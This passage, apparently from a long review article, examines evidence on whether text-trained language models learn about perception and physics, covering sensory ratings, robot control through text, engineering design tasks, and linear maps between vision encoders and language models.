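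Part of the gap may come from how models use a rating scale. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 others. Before training, the model's ratings of how visual a word is correlated at −0.08 with people's, even though the model accepts images. The researchers also used the ratings on all the senses and actions to calculate how similar the words were to one another. Training raised the correlation between the model's similarities and the human ones from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised it to 0.58 for English words.

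The training could not have supplied the ratings of the test words, so the model must already have had much of the relevant information. Wu and colleagues describe the change as a reorganization of the model's concepts, but they measured only its ratings, and the model may simply have learned what the questions meant. The improvement was also narrow, since training on sensory information in a question-and-answer format hardly helped the model give ratings.

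Newer models still differ from people on tasks that don't ask for ratings. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) had 21 models list properties of abstract concepts and found a large, consistent difference from what people list. It also found evidence of features related to the senses and to internal states inside the open Gemma models, so a model can evidently have such information without bringing it up as a person would.

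### Learning about appearance without sight

People born blind also have to learn about color from language, although they can touch and hear the world. Blind adults know that orange is closer to red than to blue, whereas John Locke thought that a blind person might learn that marigolds are yellow but take yellow to be a texture. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), blind adults also understand that two bananas are likely to be the same color, and why.

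Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort 30 animals by appearance. The two groups' results correlated at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for skin texture and only 0.35 for color. Sighted people consistently made groups of white, pink or black animals, and blind people did not. Among the smaller differences, only sighted people put elephants, rhinos, hippos and pigs together by skin texture, and only they judged bears to be larger than cows.

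Blind people did not do best on color, even though sighted people described it most consistently. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer appearance from what kind of animal something is, rather than remembering descriptions of it. Someone who knows that bats are flying mammals can work out that they have fur and wings, but can't work out in the same way that crows are black.

This argument has a gap, because people can easily describe a crow's color but seldom have a reason to. In a published reply to the study, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argue that the way sighted people talk does little to teach blind people which colors animals usually have. A language model has an advantage because its training text includes encyclopedias, which do mention the color of crows.

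Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 how many colors various objects were likely to have. Some objects, such as a book of fairy tales, are colorful for a reason, while others, such as an instruction manual, don't need to be. All three gave higher numbers for the first kind. On average, an individual blind person's answers correlated at 0.59 with those of sighted people and at 0.50 with GPT-4's.

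The objects came in pairs of similar shape, which allowed a finer test. GPT-4's judgments of the difference in colors within each pair correlated at 0.60 with those of blind people and at 0.23 with those of sighted people, though the second correlation was not statistically significant. Thirty pairs are too few to conclude that GPT-4 reasons about appearance as blind people do. The researchers call this GPT-4 a text-only version, but that may describe only its inputs, not its training data. When asked about the manual, it referred to most manuals "I've seen", so its explanations are a poor guide to where its answers came from.

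### The look and sound of written words

Written language has a look and a sound that text-only models don't receive. Lee and Lim (2024) built H-Test around this in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (first titled "Tasks that language models don't learn"). Its ten tasks include telling palindromes from other words, rhyming pairs from non-rhyming ones, and sentences with a stray capital letter from those without. The prompt contains 50 examples sorted into groups A and B, but not the rule for sorting them.

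The human participants got everything right. Guessing scores 50%, and five of the six text-only models averaged between 44.8% and 52.3%. The sixth, Claude 2, scored 60.4%. Larger models and more examples didn't help much, and training GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples per task made no significant difference. Asking for a chain of thought usually lowered scores. In one case the rule was about final punctuation, but the model reasoned about umbrellas and the weather.

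The models' errors probably arise more from tokenization, which hides the spelling of words, and from training that favors meaning when models look for a rule, than from the lack of sensory experience that Lee and Lim blame. A short program with no senses can check whether a sentence ends in a period, and a blind person reading Braille would notice it too. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which accept images, averaged 75.0% and 76.2%, scores that Lee and Lim could not explain. Adding image input to an open model left it at 54.9%, close to guessing.

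No H-Test results seem to exist for models from 2025 or 2026. Current models probably do much better, because they can spell out words and try one rule after another before answering. Their scores on rhyme are harder to predict. GPT-4o scored 94% on palindromes but only 56% on rhymes, and English spelling is an unreliable guide to sound, as "cough" and "though" show.

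## Physical reasoning and robot control through text

People learn much of what they know about weight, balance and friction by handling things, which a text-only model has never done. It can still attempt three kinds of physical task. It can answer questions about objects, such as whether a laptop will rest on eggs; predict what a system will do, such as where a weight on a spring will be in one second; and choose actions while receiving feedback, as when it steers a robot. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. General remarks about eggs may be enough to answer a question, while a prediction has to be right at a particular moment. A model can control a robot well even if it predicts poorly, because feedback lets it correct its errors.

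### A book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail

In the early tests that also produced the unicorn, Bubeck and colleagues asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. According to Deccan Herald's *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, the model suggested arranging the eggs in three rows on the book and putting the laptop on top, and the ingenuity of its answer startled the researchers. Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance* adds that the model's stack also had an empty bottle on the laptop and the nail on the bottle cap, point up.

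The order is sensible, but some of GPT-4's reasons are wrong. It wrote that the nail's sharp tip would stop it from rolling off, but the tip points up, so only the flat head can do that. It also wrote that the bottle would add balance, but a tall object on top makes a stack easier to topple. A model could produce this mix of good and bad reasoning from familiar remarks about fragile eggs and flat laptops, without representing the stack as a whole. Outsiders couldn't repeat the test because Microsoft used an unreleased version of GPT-4 that it described as more powerful than the public one.

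One success on one prompt would prove little even if it were repeatable. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) describes a prompt in which six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but incorrectly answered five in 2022. The report also criticizes a retest that used only questions GPT-3 had previously got wrong, since this could detect improvement but not decline. A collection of striking successes has the opposite bias because it leaves out failures.

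Altered versions of a problem are more informative. Swapping the eggs for light bulbs should leave the answer much the same, and swapping the laptop for a cushion should change it. A model that recalls a solution will tend to fail one of these tests. In Scientific American's *You Can Probably Beat ChatGPT at These Math Brainteasers. Here’s Why*, the writer turned the missiles in a mathematics puzzle into boats and changed the numbers, and ChatGPT got it wrong again.

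*NEWTON* (2023) makes such swaps in bulk, for instance by asking whether a blueberry, whipped cream, a hamburger or a bath mat should go at the bottom of a box. The answer is the bath mat. *ESI-Bench* (2026) chooses objects from random lists and has a physics simulator try every stacking order, so the correct answer doesn't depend on what sounds plausible to a reader. In *IMBench* (2026), a correct verbal answer isn't enough, because a robot has to build the stack or balance a rod on a ridge 8 millimeters wide.

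### Continuing a motion

Prediction tests usually give the model past positions and have it predict the next ones. Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, turned sine waves into whole numbers from 0 to 100 and had text-only models continue them. Several models continued the waves almost perfectly. The larger models also did better at continuing a person's sweeping motion, recorded as the positions and angles of a robot's hand.

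A model may not need to know any physics to make these forecasts. *Context parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025) describes a very simple forecasting method: take the last few values, find the most similar earlier stretch, and copy what came after it. If the values so far are 2, 5, 9, 6, 2, 5, the method matches the final "2, 5" to the first one and forecasts 9, then 6. On 135 chaotic systems, this method beat six specialized forecasting models. Zhang and Gilpin didn't test language models, but they point out that language models contain induction heads, circuits that copy in much the same way. Copying would also explain why forecasts improve with a longer history, which is more likely to contain a close match.

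Copying can't fully explain the results, because Mirchandani and colleagues also used waves that kept growing, whose correct continuation includes values that had not yet appeared. But the increase from one swing to the next is still a numerical pattern. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) describes another general method. A small network trained on one physical system forecast a different one by estimating from the prompt how the new system's states tend to evolve.

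Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* that text-only models can represent physical concepts. They gave the text-only model Qwen3-14B the positions of three masses joined in a line by two springs, then had it predict the third mass's position for 32 more steps. The model's activations correlated with the system's energy, most strongly in the middle layers, although the prompt never gave the energy.

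The task was easier than it sounds, because the prompt supplied the true positions of the other two masses at every step. The springs connect the masses only to one another, so total momentum stays constant and

m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + m₃x₃ = a + bt,

where m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the masses, x₁, x₂ and x₃ their positions, t the time, and a and b constants. The third position is therefore

x₃ = (a + bt − m₁x₁ − m₂x₂) / m₃.

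This is a weighted sum, and a model could estimate its weights from the history without representing energy or springs.

The correlation with total energy is also weaker evidence than it looks. Total energy is constant within each run, so each run supplies only one value. Song and colleagues analyzed 20 successful and 20 failed runs, and with thousands of activations, some will match 20 values well by chance. Kinetic and potential energy change from moment to moment, so those correlations are more convincing. In successful runs, the activations that correlated with energy also seemed to contribute more to the predicted digits. Unlike the Othello experimenters, Song and colleagues estimated this contribution mathematically and did not alter the activations, so they have not shown that the model uses energy to make its predictions.

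### One step of a walking robot

A language model can control a robot it can't sense directly if other software translates sensor readings into text and the model's text into motor commands. In *Prompt a Robot to Walk with Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 control a simulated A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motorized joints.

1. The simulator reported 33 readings, including the body's speed and the joints' positions.
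2. A program turned each reading x into a whole number from 0 to 200:

   n = 200 (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min), rounded.

   If a joint can turn from −1 to 1 radian (a range made up for this example) and is at 0.14, then n = 200 × 1.14 / 2 = 114.
3. The program added these numbers to a prompt that described the robot and the task and listed the readings and commands from the last 50 steps, which covered five seconds.
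4. GPT-4 replied with 12 whole numbers, one per joint. Suppose that the number for this joint was 120.
5. The program converted 120 back into a target angle, 0.20.
6. A conventional controller moved the joint toward the target. In its standard form, such a controller applies the torque

   τ = P (q* − q) − D v,

   where q* is the target angle, q the current angle and v the joint's speed. Wang and colleagues set P to 20 and D to 0.5. For a joint at rest, the torque is 20 × (0.20 − 0.14) = 1.2. If the joint is already moving toward the target at 1 radian per second, the torque falls to 0.7.

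The controller recalculated the torque 200 times per simulated second, and GPT-4 chose new targets 10 times. GPT-4 was too slow to do this in real time, so the simulation paused while it answered.

The robot walked on flat and uneven ground, though less well than under controllers trained for walking. A second robot, ANYmal, also walked on flat ground in another simulator. Wang and colleagues tried six language models, and only GPT-4 succeeded. They describe the models as trained purely on text, which is doubtful for GPT-4.

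The prompt started with a recording from a controller that could already make the robot walk, so GPT-4 may have only continued the rhythm. Some results count against this. The robot failed to walk when the prompt listed past commands but no sensor readings, so continuing the rhythm of the commands was not enough. It also rarely walked when the prompt didn't describe the task and what the numbers meant, which a model that only continued a pattern shouldn't need. However, each test used only five ten-second trials per condition, and small changes in wording could ruin the robot's gait.

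The number format mattered just as much. In 20-second trials with a shorter list of readings, the robot succeeded 60% of the time with whole numbers and never with the original decimals. GPT-4 processes a number like 114 as one token but splits decimals into several. An understanding of how legs work should not depend on the number format, although a model can't apply what it has learned to numbers it misreads.

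### Balancing a pole without being told about it

Mirchandani and colleagues tried a simpler task, CartPole, in which a player keeps a pole upright by pushing the cart beneath it left or right. The prompt was a list of earlier attempts, each starting with its score, followed by the pole's angle and speed and the chosen push at each step. One attempt might begin "52: 40 50, 1, 40 54, 2", where 1 means left and 2 means right. The prompt then started a new attempt with a higher score than the model had achieved so far, and the model filled in the pushes. After 100 random attempts and 100 of its own, the text-only model text-davinci-003 had learned to rock the cart back and forth without help from a separate controller, and it usually kept the pole up for longer.

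Nothing in these prompts mentioned a pole or a cart, so general pattern completion is the natural explanation. In another experiment, the same model solved 85 of 800 visual puzzles written as grids of digits. When random tokens from its vocabulary replaced the digits, it still solved 44 on average, about half as many, even though the symbols had no useful meaning. Mirchandani and colleagues considered the method unsuitable for use outside the laboratory, partly because it was slow and expensive.

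### Designing rockets and catapults

In engineering design, a model has time to think and a simulator computes the physics. In *LLMs for Engineering* (Simonds, 2025), models chose a rocket's motor, dimensions, materials and parachutes, and could revise the design after receiving the results of each simulated flight. An experienced amateur from university rocket competitions did the same tasks.

The first task was to reach an altitude of 3,048 meters, and the second was to land near a distant target. Scores are out of 100.

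| | Altitude | Landing |
|---|---|---|
| Human, first design | 44.3 | 46 |
| Human, best design | 76.6 | 91.6 |
| Best general model, average without feedback | 62.1 (Claude 3.7) | 31.2 (o1) |
| Best general model, best design with feedback | 75.7 (Claude 3.7) | 71.8 (o1) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B after reinforcement learning | 80.0 | 95.6 |

Simonds concludes that the models have absorbed basic physics and engineering because their first designs for altitude were strong. But altitude accounted for only half of that score, and the rest rewarded rockets that were cheap, stayed intact, drifted little and landed softly. A $100 rocket that barely left the ground and came down at 5 meters per second would score about 10 + 10 + 13.5 + 12 = 45.5, more than the human's first design. The landing scores are harder to earn this way, and the models started well behind on them.

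The small text-only Qwen model beat the human on both tasks, but it had trained on the same tasks for about 3,000 simulated flights, while the human had ten attempts. Its success shows that a text-only model can learn from a simulator, but not that it could design a different rocket or that it learned why its design worked.

*Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested design more broadly by having models build vehicles, catapults and other machines in the game Besiege. The models wrote each machine as a program that attached one part at a time. The game switched on the motors on a fixed schedule, so clever control could not make up for a bad design. The better models produced machines with sensible parts, such as a throwing arm with a counterweight, but they often attached a part to the wrong piece, turned it the wrong way or left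 out a support. Some described a reasonable mechanism but wrote a program for something else.

We would expect this pattern if the models were recalling engineering text. Many books explain that a catapult needs a counterweight, but few specify which face of which block to attach it to. When Zhang and colleagues gave other models plans written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the machines those models built came closer to the intended mechanism but still had assembly errors. The models also did much better when they stated which part attached to which than when they gave coordinates. Similarly, models solve mazes more easily from lists of connections than from grids.

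Feedback from the simulator helped, especially when it showed what had gone wrong rather than just giving a score. But the models still tended to keep adjusting their first idea, while human novices more often started over. Reinforcement learning improved the best machines that Qwen2.5-14B found, but mostly by refining designs it already had.

Newer models can write the simulation itself. In *Text2Sim* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 88.6 for the physical quality of its simulations, and a system that added expert notes and a separate critic scored 95.3. Another system, Code2Worlds, scored 67.9. In one scene, it scripted an object's main movements as an animation instead of computing them from forces, which can look right without simulating any physics.

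### Robots with cameras

By 2026, researchers had largely moved robot control to models that receive camera images. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controls a robot without robot-specific training or a separate learned controller. *RoboICL* (2026) adds recorded demonstrations to the same model's prompt. The table compares these papers with the recent tests of prediction and design.

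| Test | Input to the model | Feedback | What did the physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Text only | True positions of two masses at every step | Nothing; the model predicted the numbers |
| Simonds | Text only, though some of the models accept images | Results of each flight | A flight simulator |
| Zhang and colleagues | Text only, though some of the models accept images | Simulation results between revisions | A game engine, with motors on a fixed schedule |
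| *An Unexpected Robot Policy* | Text and three camera views | New views, joint angles and the remaining error after each move | Software that carried out each target movement |
| *RoboICL* | Text and images | Images and robot state after each batch of actions | A simulator that ran 25 actions per second |

The commands can still be text. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) describes a vision-language model that writes a direction, a distance, a rotation and a gripper setting in ordinary tokens. At each position, a program rules out every token that would break the format, so the command is always readable, though it may be a poor choice. In *Language Movement Primitives* (2026), the model only sets the parameters of a movement, and a mathematical formula generates the smooth path the robot follows.

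*ActionCodec2* (2026) compares ways for GPT-6 Astra to control a robot that must find the right order of three blocks by trial and error. The model needed fewer decisions and less written reasoning when it used tokens that each stood for a short motion than when it specified the exact position of the robot's hand. A robot's success therefore partly reflects how much the designers built into the commands.

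### Telling concepts from patterns and recall

Pattern completion explains the pole-balancing well, and recalled engineering text explains much of the machine design. The evidence that models use physical concepts is weaker, partly because a model can succeed at most of these tests without them, either by copying from a long history or by using repeated feedback for trial and error.

A better test would change the physics in words and provide no new data. For example, a prompt could list the positions of a swinging pendulum and then state that its string is now four times as long. A model that copies would continue the old rhythm. For small swings, the period is

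T = 2π √(L / g),

where L is the string's length and g the strength of gravity, so the correct period is twice as long. But the formula is in every physics textbook, and a model could recall it and do the arithmetic. The test would need systems that no textbook covers, such as a pile of oddly shaped blocks after someone removes one from the middle, with a simulator to supply the right answers.

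## Connecting a text-trained model to images

In the experiments so far, researchers converted information to text before giving it to the model, writing maze walls as lists, colors as codes, and joint angles as whole numbers. They can also skip the text and feed a text-trained model the output of a vision encoder. If the two networks were trained separately and a very simple connection lets the text-trained model use the encoder's output, the networks must have organized some of what they learned in similar ways.

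### Two frozen networks and a small map

A language model first replaces each token with a vector called its embedding. The later layers work only on vectors, so they also accept vectors that belong to no token, and the basic method for connecting the model to images uses this.

1. Take a text-trained language model and a vision encoder, and freeze both, so that training cannot change their parameters.
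2. Have the encoder turn an image into one or more vectors v.
3. Convert each v into a vector the size of an embedding with a small trainable map P. In the simplest version P is linear, so each number it produces is a weighted sum of the numbers in v.
4. Put the result in front of the image's caption, y₁, …, yₘ, and adjust only P to reduce the loss

   L(P) = −Σₖ log p(yₖ | Pv, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁).

Training uses the ordinary loss for predicting text, with an image added to the context. The language model learns nothing new because its parameters stay fixed. If the connected system has an ability that the captions did not teach, that ability must come from the language model's text training or from the image encoder.

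An early version of the method froze only the language model. In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) connected a text-only model with seven billion parameters to a vision encoder that they trained from scratch on about three million captioned images. The encoder in their system, called Frozen, learned to turn each image into two vectors that led the language model to write the right caption. They then tested the system on answering questions about photographs, a task it had not been trained on, with up to four worked examples in the prompt.

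| | No examples | One example | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen language model | 29.5% | 35.7% | 38.2% |
| The same, with every image blacked out | 26.2% | 33.5% | 33.3% |
| Language model also trained on the captions | 24.0% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Whole system trained from scratch | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the score did not depend on the image. A model can do quite well by guessing from the question alone. For example, the answer to a question about a banana's color is usually yellow. The images added 3 to 5 points with either zero or four examples. Training the language model on the captions made its answers worse, probably because three million captions contain far less text than it had already learned from.

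Some answers needed knowledge that was not in the captions. The caption collection replaced people's names with general words such as "person", so when Frozen named the Wright brothers as the inventors of an airplane in a photograph, it must have learned the name from text. The researchers picked that example from about five attempts. On a benchmark of questions that require outside knowledge, Frozen scored 12.6% with four examples, and a version with a much smaller language model scored 6.6%.

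Frozen's image encoder was trained to reduce the language model's errors, so it could have learned any vectors that did so. Its results therefore do not show that separately trained networks organize concepts in similar ways.

### Encoders that learned with and without words

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) froze an image encoder and GPT-J, a text-only language model with six billion parameters, and trained only a linear map between them. They compared three encoders: CLIP, trained on images with full captions; NFRN50, trained on photographs sorted into named categories; and BEIT, trained on images alone to predict hidden parts of them. An untrained copy of NFRN50 served as a baseline for how well the map could do without useful information about the image.

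| Encoder | Caption score | Captions naming the right animal | Questions answered correctly, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 43.9 | 59% | 40.3% |
| NFRN50 | 28.5 | 43% | 39.2% |
| BEIT | 18.9 | 13% | 31.7% |
| NFRN50, untrained | 5.0 | 0.4% | 37.4% |

The caption score measures how closely a caption matches ones that people wrote. CLIP's success is weak evidence for a shared organization, since CLIP had already learned from captions to arrange images much as language does. BEIT was not trained on captions, so its results matter most. It clearly beat the untrained encoder on captions, and its mistakes were reasonable. When it got an animal wrong, the animal it most often named instead shared 62% of 85 listed properties, such as stripes or claws, with the right one, compared with 68% for NFRN50 and 59% for CLIP. A linear map was therefore enough to pass on roughly what kind of animal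 was in the picture.

It was not enough for the details. With BEIT attached, the language model answered fewer questions correctly than the 37.0% it answered with no image. The encoder was partly responsible, because probes found less information about exact categories in BEIT's vectors than in the other two encoders' vectors. When Merullo and colleagues used a version of BEIT with further training on labeled photographs, its caption score rose to 45.3, slightly above CLIP's. Rabbits and squirrels are both small, brown and furry, and training without labels does little to make an encoder separate them sharply.

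The captions can also make the connection look better than it is. If the image vectors convey only a beach, the language model may mention a sandcastle because the two often occur together in text, and the picture may happen to contain one.

### Recognizing a bird without the word "bird"

In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) tested for knowledge that could only have come from text. They used photographs of objects in 1,216 specific categories, such as crow or koala, which belong to 53 broader categories, such as bird or animal. Their image encoder, DINOv2, had learned from images without captions or labels, and their main language models came from the Qwen3 family.

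They trained the map on yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a crow in this image?" In the strictest version, none of these questions mentioned a broader category such as "bird". They then asked the system whether new photographs contained a bird. They scored the answers with macro F1, which gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" answers and has a maximum of 100. Qwen3-8B scored 78.4. Always giving the more common answer would score 39.2, and flipping a coin would score nearly 50.

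Smaller Qwen3 models also did well. When Xu and colleagues replaced the models' parameters with random ones, the system still learned the specific categories but was close to chance on the broader ones. The link from crow to bird therefore came from training on text. That crows are birds is a common fact in text, but the system used it in a new format, applying the word "bird" to photographs even though it had never been given an image with that label.

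The language model may just be applying a rule that crows are birds. Xu and colleagues tested this by training the map on false labels.

| Labels in training | Example | Qwen3-8B's score |
|---|---|---|
| True | Photographs of crows labeled "crow" | 78.4 |
| Shuffled within broader categories | Photographs of penguins labeled "crow" | 79.8 |
| Shuffled across all categories | Photographs of kayaks labeled "crow" | 50.0 |

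When labels were shuffled across all categories, a model that followed the rule would have been marked correct for concluding that a picture of a kayak contains a bird. Instead, the model scored at chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that the transfer depends on the members of a category looking alike. Consistent with this, categories whose photographs were more similar to one another transferred better, while the language model's accuracy on text questions about a category made no measurable difference. GPT-3 showed a similar pattern on Patel and Pavlick's color test, where it coped with rotated colors but did much worse with randomly assigned names.

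However, the map might be causing the failure, rather than the language model. With true labels, the map can send all photographs of birds to the same region as the words for birds, but with scrambled labels it has to memorize arbitrary pairs. It may then find vectors that make the language model answer "yes" to "crow" but otherwise have little in common with the word's own vector. Those vectors would give the language model no basis for inferring "bird".

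A better test keeps each group of photographs together but attaches it to the wrong category, such as by giving the names of birds to photographs of school supplies. Xu and colleagues ran this test on a smaller dataset and scored 51.5 with the swap and 57.5 without it. They count both scores as above chance because always giving the more common answer would score 34.7. But random guessing would again score about 50, so the swapped version shows little transfer, if any.

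Another question was whether a system trained on "below" could work out "above", but the system never learned to recognize "below".

### Matching descriptions to unfamiliar pictures

The map can also run from text to images. Ruthardt, Burghouts and colleagues (2024), in *Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment*, trained a linear map that sends a text vector t into the space of DINOv2's image vectors. To classify an image with vector v, their system picks the category c whose description lands closest:

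c* = the c that maximizes cos(v, P t(c)).

The map was trained on some categories and tested on others. For aircraft, it was trained on 50 types and tested on distinguishing 20 more. With arbitrary codes in place of text vectors, the average score over four sets of images was 4.5%, close to guessing, because a code for one aircraft contains no information about another. With vectors for the category names, the score was 14.2% for the older BERT-Large and 42.8% for Gemma-2 9B. Replacing the names with encyclopedia-style articles written by a language model raised Gemma's score only to 45.0%, so its vector for a bare name already contained most of the useful information.

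Across language models, these scores correlated at 0.768 with results on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, so language skill accounts for about 59% of the variation in the visual scores. The correlation alone can't explain why better models score higher, because they are usually larger and have learned from more text, which probably includes more about rare birds and aircraft. Ruthardt and colleagues isolated one cause by comparing models of the same size trained on the same data. Those trained to predict the next token scored 2.7 points higher on average than those trained to fill in missing words.

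They then built a general image classifier called ShareLock, with a somewhat larger map trained on 563,000 captioned images. It correctly sorted 51.5% of photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The original CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 68.4%, and a CLIP model trained on 2.8 million scored 16.0%. The second comparison favors ShareLock, which started with a strong vision encoder, whereas CLIP learned everything from the captioned images. LiT is a better comparison because it used the same vision encoder and captions as ShareLock but retrained BERT as its text model. It scored 44.5%.

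ShareLock did surprisingly well in languages that were rare in its captions. A version trained on 8.5 million mostly English captions classified 38.7% of the photographs correctly when the category names were in Chinese, compared with 1.4% for the original CLIP. The map had little or no Chinese to learn from, but it could still work because Llama-3, ShareLock's language model, presumably gives similar vectors to English and Chinese words with the same meaning.

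Relations between objects did not transfer. In the Winoground test, two captions use the same words in a different order, such as "a dog chases a child" and "a child chases a dog", and a system has to match each to its picture. ShareLock chose the right caption for both pictures and the right picture for both captions on 9.5% of the items, compared with 16.7% for random guessing and 85.5% for people. The language model almost certainly represents the difference between the two sentences, but compressing each sentence into a single vector may lose it. The original CLIP, which also uses a single vector per sentence, scored 8.3%.

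### Which text prepares a model for images

Han and colleagues instead trained language models from scratch on selected kinds of text. They ran more than 100 experiments, but the later training with images also changed the language model, so their results isolate the effect of text training less clearly than results from frozen models do.

The researchers used another model to label passages as either reasoning (code, mathematics and science) or text about the visual world (objects, their appearance and their positions). They then varied the share of each kind while keeping the total at 30 billion tokens. Performance on questions about images rose steadily as reasoning text increased to 75% of the total, then leveled off. A little text about the visual world helped, but adding more made hardly any difference.

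Han and colleagues next tested 30 mixtures. The best, with about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual text, averaged 32.7% over 16 benchmarks. The worst averaged 30.7%, and a mixture with 70% reasoning text reached 32.6%. They used a single random seed throughout, so differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be noise. The results generally support using a lot of reasoning text and some visual text, but not those exact percentages.

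A larger test had a similar result. It compared two models with seven billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. One model's training mixture was chosen for language tasks, and the other's contained more reasoning text. The second model scored higher on images, 38.6% to 37.3%.

Part of such gains may have little to do with vision. Han and colleagues also had both large models practice on the visual questions without the images. This "blind" practice raised each model's final score by about 0.9 points, not much less than the 1.3 points gained from the better mixture. It evidently taught the models to answer some questions from the wording and general knowledge.

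This makes another finding by Han and colleagues harder to interpret. Reasoning text improved performance on reasoning questions by about the same amount with three very different vision encoders, which they take as evidence that reasoning learned from text applies to any modality. But the gains would also be similar across encoders if reasoning text only made models better at answering without the image. Giving blacked-out images to the models trained on each mixture would help distinguish between these explanations.

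They also had a separate language model grade the systems' explanations of their answers. When the share of code reasoning in the text went from 0% to 100%, the share of explanations that were logically sound rose from 4.5% to 9.5%, and the explanations became about six times as long. Even the best of these small models therefore seldom reasoned soundly about an image. (Developers can also teach reasoning after the initial training, which the next section covers.)

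Their evidence that perception depends more on training with images comes partly from removing questions from that training. Removing the perception questions hurt the model's reading of text and charts most, while removing the reasoning questions did little harm to perception. No specific kind of text reliably improved perception. Ordinary web pages were the best source, especially for recognizing small objects, perhaps because such varied text mentions so many minor things.

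### The hypothesis of a shared representation

One possible explanation for why a network trained on sentences fits one trained on photographs is the hypothesis, mentioned earlier, that networks are converging on a shared model of reality. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, named it after Plato's cave, whose prisoners know the world only by its shadows. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, so they expect larger and more general networks to develop increasingly similar representations. The idea of natural abstractions in AI safety is related. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that some information is available through only one sense; touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its color.

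It is impossible to compare the vectors of two networks number by number, since the third number in one has nothing to do with the third number in the other. Huh and colleagues therefore compare neighborhoods. Take n captioned images. For each image i, let Xₖ(i) be the k images that the vision model places nearest to it, and let Yₖ(i) be the k images whose captions the language model places nearest to its caption. The overlap score is

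S = (1/n) Σᵢ |Xₖ(i) ∩ Yₖ(i)| / k.

A score of 1 means that every item has the same neighbors in both models. In a made-up example with six photographs and k = 1, the vision model groups birds by posture, and the language model groups them by species.

| Photograph | Nearest image | Nearest caption | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow on a fence | Magpie on a fence | Crow in flight | 0 |
| Crow in flight | Magpie in flight | Crow on a fence | 0 |
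| Magpie on a fence | Crow on a fence | Magpie in flight | 0 |
| Magpie in flight | Crow in flight | Magpie on a fence | 0 |
| Kayak | Canoe | Canoe | 1 |
| Canoe | Kayak | Kayak | 1 |

The score is 2/6 ≈ 0.33. Removing the crow in flight and the magpie on a fence raises it to 1, even though the models haven't changed. Only one crow and one magpie remain, so each has only one other bird as a possible neighbor, and the two models agree on every neighbor. The score also depends on k. If k is 3 and all six photographs are in the set, each bird's neighbors are the other three birds in both models, so all four birds score 1.

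Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and k = 10. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighborhoods overlapped with those of vision models. Better vision models also overlapped more with language models. Han and colleagues used the same kind of score on their own models. Training on more reasoning text generally raised the overlap, but the overlap peaked when reasoning text made up 75% of the training data and was lower when it made up all of it.

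### From a thousand images to millions

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the measurement with far more images. At k = 10, the overlap between DINOv2 and the text-only model OpenLlama fell from 0.135 with 1,024 images (between one and two shared neighbors out of ten) to 0.008 with 15 million. At k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

Adding images makes the test harder, as in the bird example, because each model finds closer neighbors, and these have more chances to differ between models. But this alone does not explain the collapse. Two vision models, or two language models, still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 on the large collections, so there is also a real difference between text and images.

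An overlap of 0.008 is tiny, but chance would give less than one in a million, so the text and image models still had something in common. When Koepke and colleagues set k to 1% of the images, the overlap hardly changed as the collection grew. In a collection of 15 million images, 1% is 150,000, so this is agreement about broad regions such as birds or boats. That is enough for some of the tasks above. A system can tell that a photograph contains a bird by placing it somewhere among the birds, but naming the species takes finer agreement.

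The trend toward more overlap in better language models also weakened, and it disappeared with a million images and k = 10. Contrary to the earlier trend, newer models that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge did not overlap more with DINOv2 on the original 1,024 images. The trend partly continued when Koepke and colleagues measured language skill by text prediction or a test of common sense.

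One objection is that ordinary captions leave out most of what is in a picture, so Koepke and colleagues had a Gemini model write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. This time they compared how the text and vision models ranked all pairs of photographs by similarity. Longer captions brought the rankings closer together, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. At that point, text and vision models agreed only 51% to 58% as much as vision models agreed with each other. Missing detail in captions therefore explains some of the disagreement, but a large gap remains even with detailed captions.

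Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and images share a coarse structure but differ in the details. One of their results fits this poorly. Within single ImageNet categories, agreement between text and images was 77% to 85% as high as agreement between vision models. For the averages of whole categories, it was about 84% as high (0.79 against 0.94). By this measure, text and images agreed about as well on details as on broad categories. However, vision models may agree less with one another about details, which would make their agreement an easier standard to meet.

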